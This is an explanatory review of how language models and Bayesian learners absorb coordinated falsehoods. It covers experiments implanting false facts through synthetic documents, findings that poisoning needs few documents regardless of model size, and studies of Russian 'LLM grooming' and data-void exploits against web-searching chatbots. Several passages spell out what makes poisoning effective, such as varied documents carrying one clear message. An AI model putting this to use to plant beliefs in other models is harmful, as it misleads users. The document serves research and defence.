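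This argument from simplicity works well against unrelated errors, since a hundred of them need a hundred explanations, but a coordinated campaign needs only one. Suppose one theory holds that X is true and the corpus is honest, and another holds that X is false and somebody has made the corpus look just as it would if X were true. The second theory's description can be the honest theory's plus perhaps 20 bits for the deception. Those 20 bits make the honest theory about a million times more probable at the start, and that ratio stays the same however large the corpus grows. But the prior favours the honest theory just as strongly when the campaign is real and that theory is false.

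Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations dominate, and they say this assumption needs testing. They support it partly by arguing that human beliefs generally result from the state of the world, but a campaign is an exception. Their analysis doesn't cover data that an adversary has selected, although they think such an attack would be difficult.

The false theory is sometimes simpler even without a campaign. A rule with no exceptions is shorter than the true rule with its exceptions, and Krestnikov found that models trained on mathematics did not filter out errors that followed a consistent rule. In the guardrail example, "the log shows harm" is probably much easier to define than "harm occurred", so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong theory before any record had failed.

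How often campaigns happen is a better guide to their prior probability than how many bits they take to describe. A learner could estimate this frequency from claims that anchors have since settled, but the estimate will probably be too low because it misses campaigns that nobody exposed. In the opening example, with even odds on X and a campaign that imitates honest disagreement, a campaign prior of 0.1% gives X a probability of 99.9%, and a prior of 10% gives it 91%. A learner with no good reason to choose between these priors can report the whole range from 91% to 99.9%, as some robust Bayesian methods do.

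## What language models learn from consistent falsehoods

If a false account fits the corpus as well as the true one, an ideal Bayesian may never decide between them. Language models only approximate that ideal, so researchers have also tested them directly by training them on deliberately falsified text. In these experiments, a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true.

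Experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from most of its text, start with an untrained model and show it true and false claims together. Experiments on fine-tuning start with a finished model, which has usually learned the truth already, and train it further on a much smaller set of documents. Results from one kind of experiment may therefore not apply to the other.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

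Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems and put each into a training corpus twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the errors in each type of problem followed a single false rule, so the wrong answers were as systematic as the right ones. Krestnikov then trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) on each version.

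The usual test of such a model presents one right and one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. This exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose an error can take twelve forms and the model hasn't memorised which one the corpus used for each problem. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in the corpus gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. It passes the test every time, even though the wrong answers together also have a probability of 50%.

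Krestnikov therefore compares the right answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(right answer) ÷ (P(right answer) + total probability of all possible wrong answers)

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take.

With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. The usual test gave 87.4%, which makes the preference for the right answer look about four times as large, measured from 50%. The smaller models scored below 50%, at least partly because they put some probability on answers that never occur. A model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% of its probability to the right answers even when its corpus contained no false rule. On a second corpus, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred the right answer, and the score reached 59.4% at 86 million.

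With a consistent false rule, the right answer's share ranged from 43.5% for the smallest model to 48.8% for the largest. These figures do not show a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Results were similar for Wikipedia text. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in half of the paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

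Training rewards a model for reproducing the frequencies in its corpus, so the nine extra points for random errors are a failure of prediction.

Random errors still do less harm than consistent ones when a model has to write an answer. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with consistent ones. With random errors, a model that always writes its most probable answer can get a problem right simply because the wrong answers split the remaining probability, whereas a consistent error concentrates it on one wrong answer.

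### Why predictable errors survive

Krestnikov first attributed these results to compression, since random errors take much longer to describe than a single false rule. He withdrew this explanation in the revised paper because the evidence for it came from measures that split the probability of the wrong answers.

In one experiment, Krestnikov replaced a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. This raised the right answer's score on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another, the false rule added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models penalised long descriptions, the right answer should have had a larger share of the probability against longer tables. At 86 million parameters, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

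The table with one entry is also an exception to the main finding. Its rule is perfectly consistent because it adds the same number every time, but the right answer still had the larger share at every model size, including 62.6% in the smallest model. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it does worse than the other consistent rules.

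Predictability explains more of the results than length of description does. In a further experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how the corpus chose the one it used. These are the right answer's shares for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula that the model failed to learn | 54.8% |
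| By the last digits of three numbers in the problem | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By one false rule for all problems of a type | 49.9% |

When a single digit determined the error, the right answer's share of the probability fell well below the neutral 50%. This also happened in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. But the right answer had a 65.1% share when compared with only the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. Together, these figures imply that the model gave roughly 43% of the probability to the right answer, a little under a quarter to that wrong answer, and a third to wrong answers belonging to other digits. The model had apparently learned what the errors looked like without reliably learning which error went with which problem. Krestnikov could not determine whether it had moved towards the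 false system or had only become less sure of the right answers.

In these corpora, a false solution contradicts its true counterpart and little else, whereas a false claim on the web may conflict with many other records. Krestnikov also tried a corpus with chains of verification steps, and the right answers then did better on the usual test, but their share was not measured. The experiments therefore show that training has no general tendency to favor truth over a consistent falsehood, but they do not settle how well a large corpus would expose such a falsehood by contradicting its consequences.

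### Which of two conflicting claims wins

When training data mixes the truth with one consistent error, models usually prefer whichever is more frequent. Krestnikov's models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. Random errors had less effect. When only 20% of the solutions were right and the rest contained random errors, the right answer still had a share of 36.1%.

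*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in ordinary pretraining, too, a model is more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the corpus. This relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger. The study measured the recall of correct facts, but repetition presumably helps a model remember false claims too.

Models give some documents more weight than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models conflicting information in different styles. The models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and tended to favour its claims when texts conflicted. Larger models showed this preference more clearly. Li and colleagues traced it to a tendency to favour features of text that usually accompany claims most of the data supports. By changing how often a feature accompanied the majority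 view, they could create new preferences and remove old ones.

This resembles how a Bayesian learner estimates a source's reliability from its record. But here the record is the source's agreement with other documents, so it is only as accurate as those documents. If most of a corpus shares an error, a model that learns this way will give more weight to the kind of source that repeats it.

### Implanting a false fact in a finished model

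In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply fine-tuning can implant a false fact. They tested 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true and had a language model generate 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

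They compared this method with AlphaEdit, which alters the weights that store a particular association without training on documents, and with a system prompt that asserted the false fact as convincingly as possible.

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact but did not mention it. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Direct editing mostly failed to make models use the false facts in such tasks. Both the documents and the prompts succeeded, although less reliably for the most implausible facts. After training on a false law of gravity, a model even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

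The robustness tests compared models trained on documents that stated a false fact with models given the fact in a prompt. One test warned the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Another asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, but most of those trained on documents kept it, and some tried to convince the second model that it was true.

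Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most implausible facts, the probes mostly classified the implanted version as true and the original truth as false.

For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for a single pattern of activity that distinguished the false facts from the true ones. They found one that worked for most of the false facts. It failed on every fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of five about earlier events. Even where it worked, the model did not necessarily disbelieve the claim. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do, and the pattern may reflect that instead.

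*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling a model without this training to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas most of the models trained on documents did not. Role-play therefore seems unlikely to explain the main result, but belief in some facts clearly does depend on context. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text about it.

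Facts that contradict basic knowledge probably stay brittle because they conflict with so much else the model knows. Planetary orbits, physics exercises and the history of science all involve the inverse square law, and even 40,000 documents cannot revise everything connected to it. The model may use the false version of the law when asked to solve a problem but return to its old knowledge when asked for criticism. A claim about what a golfer did in 2022 is connected to far less of what the model knows. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted about 60% of the variation in success on most tests, roughly as a Bayesian would expect of a prior.

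Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) implanted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*). This shows that someone with access to a model can corrupt its medical answers. We can infer little from it about misinformation in a corpus, because the attack changes the weights directly and the model does not have to learn from false text.

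### Documents labelled as false

A Bayesian learner should not treat a document as evidence for its claims if it begins with an honest notice that they are false. Slocum and colleagues put such a notice at the top of every synthetic document, stating that the document was meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both versions weakened the models' belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

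The training objective helps to explain this. The model still has to predict the text after the notice, in which cakes bake at 450°F, and it can do this well by making 450°F more probable everywhere. It could also learn to expect 450°F only after a notice, but training would favor this distinction only if it improved the model's predictions. The ordinary web pages in the mixture probably contained too little about cakes for the distinction to help.

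Slocum and colleagues found a way to keep false facts separate from a model's ordinary answers. They trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt labeled a set of facts as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suspect that training had changed only how the model plays a role. The same instruction was much less effective when they put it at the top of documents instead of in conversations.

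In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also taught a model to accept a false fact only in the right context. Before each synthetic document, they placed a tag in the system prompt that contained the fact the document supported. With a low learning rate, which means small changes to the weights at each step, the model acted on a false fact when the tag contained it and was no more likely than before to believe it otherwise. At two higher learning rates, the belief also appeared without the tag. The learning rate, which is not part of the evidence, can therefore affect whether a model limits a false belief to its context.

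Labels and tags mark a whole document as false or conditional. Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent source of the claims, rewriting their documents to cite real and respected institutions, invented ones, or none at all. They found no strong effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, which fits the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found, but it also made the documents more generic.

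### How many false documents it takes

In the experiments on Llama, the model typically came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Additional documents helped when the fact was less plausible. We can't infer from these numbers how many false web pages would mislead a model in pretraining. The model saw the 40,000 documents about cakes at the end of its training, with almost nothing to contradict them, whereas false pages on the web are mixed with true ones that contradict them throughout training.

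An exact Bayesian learner would weigh the new documents against every recipe it had read. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the model's weights to fit the new documents, and the old recipes affect the result only through the weights the model starts with. A small batch of later documents can therefore have more influence than a much larger body of earlier evidence.

Repeating documents affects a language model in a way that it would not affect a Bayesian. Slocum and colleagues found that, for plausible facts, training on far fewer documents many times worked about as well as training on many different ones. This is double counting, like treating copied reports as independent evidence. Variety mattered more for implausible facts. Belief in one of them was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

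The variety of documents also affects how far a belief spreads. Models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the fact elsewhere. Stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered more than making them realistic. Some early documents still contained placeholders for people's names, and removing such flaws made little difference. A campaign to influence a model might therefore gain more from many kinds of document with one clear message than from convincing forgeries.

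Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the proportion of false documents instead of their number. They used continual pretraining, in which a finished model learns from new text in the same way as before. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the text covered 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold. When 10% of the texts gave the wrong answer, the models gave it in 5–9% of responses. At 50% false, the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%, with a maximum of about 64%. (The abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false, which is too high for the lower end.)

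With equal numbers of true and false texts, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time. They could already give most of the right answers to begin with, and balanced evidence should leave a Bayesian learner close to its prior. But even with only false texts, many responses were right or matched neither the true nor the false answer.

Churina and colleagues emphasise that beliefs often changed suddenly after a long period of stability. Evidence that accumulates at a steady rate can produce this pattern. If each report adds 2 bits of evidence for a claim, a learner needs only seven reports to go from 1% to 99% confidence, however many it needed to reach 1%. Its preferred answer changes at a single point during those seven reports.

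The training also made the models' common-sense reasoning much worse, and after about a thousand steps their explanations for false answers degenerated into fragments and repeated phrases. The models gave unclear answers more often to queries in Russian than to queries in English, the language of the false texts. In contrast, the false beliefs in Slocum's experiments carried over fully into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Those experiments used a larger model and mixed ordinary web pages into the training data, while Churina's corpus contained only texts about the test questions. Some of the effects in *Layer of Truth* may therefore come from this narrow training rather than from falsehood as such.

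Sutradhar and Roger varied both the number of documents per fact and the number of facts, but their goal was a model that would believe any claim placed in the tag, even one it had seen no documents about. Before this training, Qwen3-8B did so at a rate of 0.08, counting only answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt as their source. After training on 40 other false facts with one document each, the rate was 0.21. It rose to 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500.

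Adding facts helped much more than adding documents. With 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model had learned to trust the tag in general, because the training documents agreed with it. The belief was shallower than when Sutradhar and Roger trained a model directly on documents about the claim, and the model was more likely to give it up when a user objected. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to trust a source on new subjects because the source was consistent on old ones, even if most of its statements are false.

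### Larger and newer models

Larger models were no better at resisting the false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and belief in them stayed level or rose with model size. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained on conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied attacks on pretraining more generally and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with model size.

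Warning a model in advance did not weaken its belief in false facts either. Slocum and colleagues first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing their method, then implanted the false facts as before.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the models Sutradhar and Roger used in late 2026 had no more than 27 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger expect that the strongest models could be harder to mislead, because they have stronger prior knowledge and may notice more contradictions. That is plausible for falsehoods that conflict with much of what a model knows, but less so for those about obscure or recent subjects, because even a very capable model may know little that it could check them against.

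Krestnikov's results come from much smaller models and narrower corpora than those of commercial systems, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. But training also rewards larger models for reproducing the frequencies in a corpus, and the preference for right answers over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

Newer models also reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to question its own knowledge. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched from one claim to the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example it recalled that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, considered both temperatures, and settled on the false 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice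 in challenging firmly held beliefs, and longer or better reasoning might help more. A model that can search the web could also look up a recipe, though this wouldn't help if it found the false documents.

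## Coordinated false content on the web

Text planted on the web can reach an AI system's answers through training or retrieval. In training, the text enters the corpus and changes the model's weights. In retrieval, the system searches the web when someone asks a question and bases its answer on some of the pages it finds. Retrieval can put a false claim into an answer within hours, without changing the model.

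Planted text does less lasting damage when a model retrieves it than when a model is trained on it, because a company can tell its system to ignore a website. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that investigates influence operations, argues that the only remedy for a corrupted training corpus is to fully retrain the model. A single known falsehood doesn't require this, since fine-tuning can overwrite individual facts, but the developer first has to find out which facts are wrong.

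Retrieval and training leave different evidence. A citation shows that the system retrieved a page. If a model without web access can continue a long article word for word from its first sentence, the article was almost certainly in its training data. A false answer with no citation could come from either source, or from a guess.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed what researchers call the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network's pages out of their corpus. Almost none of this material is original. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation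 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A Bayesian learner should therefore treat most of the articles as copies.

The sites also seem to have few readers. The Decoder gives an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that studies disinformation, warned that the network's real audience might be AI systems, and that its articles were probably flooding their training data. This tactic is now called LLM grooming.

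A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. Many people cited this figure, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules, had chosen obscure questions, and had not separated answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The figure also does not distinguish claims the chatbots learned in training from claims they retrieved when answering.

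### What has entered the training data

DFRLab looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a negligible share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, but a network this small can still account for a large share of the pages about one obscure claim.

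Nobody has yet shown that a model absorbed these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model, but the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model did reproduce, almost verbatim, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so a page in the archive does not necessarily reach a model. Memorising an article also does not necessarily lead a model to treat its claims as true.

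Openly state-run media have a larger presence than the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from a training corpus built on Common Crawl. State media supplied only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025, but 93% of those state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control, up from 39% in 2013. That share was about 60% in 2024 and rose mainly because independent outlets such as public broadcasters opted out of web crawling. State media can supply much more of the corpus in smaller languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. The paper also cites an experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

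### Measurements of chatbots' answers

Demos, a British think tank, published a study in July 2026 of claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded it, and it is under US and EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that its finished product has safeguards that the raw model lacks.

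Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in October. Its questions were about data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable coverage. Each question concerned something that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly mentioned.

The largest study came in November from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews about Latvia's parliamentary election. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), the researchers asked 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks. The questions covered voting procedures, parties and candidates, as well as history, security and minority rights.

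A smaller test from Armenia helps explain the differences between these studies. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports the answers that the free versions of four chatbots gave to questions about seven false or manipulative narratives, asked with varied wording.

| Study | Questions | Answers | What the study counted | Share of answers |
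|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | Repetition of the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions based on Kremlin claims | 416 | Support for the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | Endorsement, or treatment as a legitimate side of a debate | 16.6% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | Seven narratives about Armenia, in neutral words | 168 | Direct propaganda | 7.2% |
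| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little other coverage | 256 | Repetition, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 54 questions about an election | 18,263 | Citation of a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

None of these studies can identify an effect of training. The Latvian study measures retrieval, because it counts citations. The Demos and Global Disinformation Index studies also examined the sources behind the answers, but a claim on a retrieved page may also have been in the model's training data. The other three studies scored what the chatbots wrote, which could have come from training or retrieval.

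### Why the figures differ

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. The 34.6% in the Latvian study is not a rate of falsehood, since the answers the researchers could check were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, cited Russia's Central Election Commission when it described Latvia's electoral system. The researchers were concerned that the answers seldom told readers who was behind such sources. The figure also depends on how the researchers judged each source's ties to the Kremlin. The most frequently cited outlet was a Russian-language site in Latvia that they assessed as following Kremlin narratives, and the share in Russian falls to 17.8% if only state-owned sources are counted.

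The 70% figure shrinks in a similar way, because many of the answers that repeated a claim also attributed it to someone or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its repetitions and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These rates are much closer to the Demos figure, though still higher.

The wording of a question can matter more than its subject. In the Armenian test, the chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to questions with a false premise. The share was 53.3% when the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for that side. This last figure mostly measures instruction-following, since a model can write a one-sided article on request without treating its claims as true.

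Language changes which pages a system finds. In Latvia, 52 of the 54 questions drew hostile-state sources more often in Russian than in Latvian. A parallel study of Sweden's election found such sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian, 0.1% in Swedish, and under 1% in Arabic and Somali. Russian differs from the other minority languages because the Russian state and its allies publish so much in it. The choice of system also matters, because the four systems had the same web to search but cited these sources at very different rates. In Russian, Gemini cited them in 57.5% of its answers and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%.

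Scarcity of other sources probably accounts for much of what remains. The Global Disinformation Index asked only about topics with almost no competing coverage and got the highest figure. The Armenian results show the same effect within a single study. When asked neutral questions, the chatbots were wrong in 11 of 24 answers about one narrative, that international celebrities had criticised the prime minister, and in one of 144 answers about the other six narratives.

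None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often people ask such questions, and only the AI companies have that data.

### Scarcity or deliberate targeting

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because reliable sources have left gaps in coverage, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. Three of their 13 questions were about well-known claims that journalists had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other ten were narrower, and five of them came from NewsGuard. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers, all to narrow questions. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, citations should have appeared across all kinds of question. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whereas a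 campaign trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics.

This is good evidence about citations, but it explains few of the false answers. Only four of the 34 answers used the network's pages to support a false claim. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, about 14 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never cited the network. Those answers could reflect training, other websites or guesswork. The study cannot show which, partly because each chatbot controlled whether it searched the web, as Alyukov and colleagues explain in their appendix.

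Scarcity is also compatible with deliberate targeting. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, replies that the findings do not contradict NewsGuard's, since propaganda works best where information is missing. Inventing an event creates such a gap, because honest sources seldom write about events that did not happen. A network that can translate everything cheaply also does not need to know in advance where the gaps are.

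Seventy-three leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company, provide separate evidence of intent. Bloomberg News reviewed the files, and according to beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, they contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks intended to shape how people and chatbots understand politics. The plans do not show whether these efforts succeeded, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

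The Latvian study does not fully support either explanation. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources, and citations of such sources did not increase before the election, when a campaign to influence it might be expected to raise them. But hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is evidence against scarcity as a complete explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the systems select sources. A topic can also be well documented in Latvian but poorly documented in Russian, in which case a system that prefers pages in the language of the question would create a scarcity of sources for questions asked in Russian.

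### When the planted reports are all there is

Planted reports have much more effect when honest reports are scarce. In the running example, a campaign needs sixty planted reports to cancel a hundred honest ones, but with no honest reports it only has to overcome the prior. If the learner's prior for the false claim is one in a thousand, five planted reports are enough to bring it to about even odds, provided it mistakes them for ordinary reports.

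Retrieval makes such cases common because the system's evidence is only the few pages that match the question. In a controlled test, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*) published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then asked three web-searching systems about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and most of the answers that used its content gave no warning. The experiment did not involve training.

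A learner that recognised the campaign would stay at its prior, however many pages it found. But campaigns can hide their common origin. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models in the Demos study cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. A learner that counted links would therefore have mistaken one source for many.

One of the Global Disinformation Index's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. Claude reported the claim but added that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the Russian defence ministry, and that it found no independent confirmation. Claude's answer is close to how a Bayesian should treat several copies of one report.

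A Bayesian could go further and treat the lack of confirmation as evidence. Suppose the ministry announces a real capture with probability 0.9 and would announce a false one with probability 0.3. Its announcement multiplies the odds of a capture by 3. Suppose also that independent monitors would by now have recorded a real capture with probability 0.8, and that they never record a false one. Their silence multiplies the odds by 0.2. The combined factor is 0.6, so the claim is now less probable than before the ministry made it.

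The absence of a rebuttal is informative only if somebody has had time to publish one. In October 2026, a fake video linked to a Russian group accused a candidate for the US Senate of misconduct. The next morning, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. At such an early stage there may be no authoritative rebuttal, whether the accusation is true or false, so a learner can infer almost nothing from the lack of one. It has to rely on its prior and on what it knows about the source.

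In a test by the Global Disinformation Index, blocking known propaganda sites hardly changed how often Claude agreed with the claim being tested. The test compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with Claude given a list of 191 sites to exclude for one answer in each pair. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result could also arise because sites outside the list carry copies of the same content, or because the question already contains the claim.

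## Robust Bayesian methods

Blocking propaganda sites works only if somebody knows which sites to block. Robust methods assume that some of the data are bad, but they don't require knowing which data are bad or what went wrong with them.

Statisticians use "robust Bayesian" both for methods that protect against bad data by changing how observations affect the posterior and for methods that protect against a bad prior by working out what would follow from many different priors. A learner with a biased corpus may need both, because a method that ignores outlying reports does not help set the prior probability of a campaign to bias the corpus.

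### Five bad reports in a hundred

The usual description of bad data is a contamination model that Peter Huber published in 1964. The data come from the distribution

P = (1 − ε)P_θ + εF

Here P_θ is the distribution the learner is trying to estimate, ε is the fraction of bad observations, and F can be any distribution. F could describe typing errors, a shared bias or the output of a campaign.

Even a small ε can make an ordinary posterior badly wrong. Suppose 100 sources report the length of the bridge in the earlier example, which is 1,000 metres long. We measure each report's error in units of 50 metres, the standard deviation of an honest report. The errors of 95 honest reports average exactly 0 and have a variance of 1. The other five are each off by 20, because someone typed 2,000 metres instead of 1,000. The learner's model treats every report as normally distributed with a variance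 of 1, and its prior is weak. Its posterior mean is the average of the reports, which is off by 5 × 20 ÷ 100 = 1, and its posterior standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. The posterior mean is therefore ten posterior standard deviations from the truth. With 10,000 reports in the same proportions, it would be a hundred posterior standard deviations away.

As with the extra zeros in the earlier example, the problem is the normal distribution's penalty for distant observations, which is d²/2 nats for a report at distance d from θ. Moving θ from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty by 19.5 nats for each of the five bad reports and raises it by half a nat, on average, for each of the 95 good ones. The total reduction of 97.5 nats exceeds the total increase of 47.5, so the likelihood is higher at θ = 1.

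### Limiting the pull of each observation

An old remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1 ÷ (π(1 + (x − θ)²)). The penalty for a report at distance d from θ then grows only as ln(1 + d²). Under the true theory, the penalty for a report at 20 is about 6 nats instead of 200, and moving θ to 1 reduces it by only 0.1 nats. With this likelihood, the estimate for the bridge is about 0.008, or 40 centimetres too long.

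A heavy-tailed likelihood is still a claim about how the data arose. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, showed how to update without such a claim. The learner chooses a loss ℓ(θ, x), which measures how badly θ fits the observation x, and updates by

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ))

where w is a weight. They derive this rule by looking for the posterior that best balances two costs, its average loss on the data and its distance from the prior. They also require that the learner reach the same posterior whether it takes two observations together or one after the other. This requirement forces the distance from the prior to be a KL divergence, and the rule follows. If the loss is minus the logarithm of a likelihood and w is 1, the rule is Bayes' rule.

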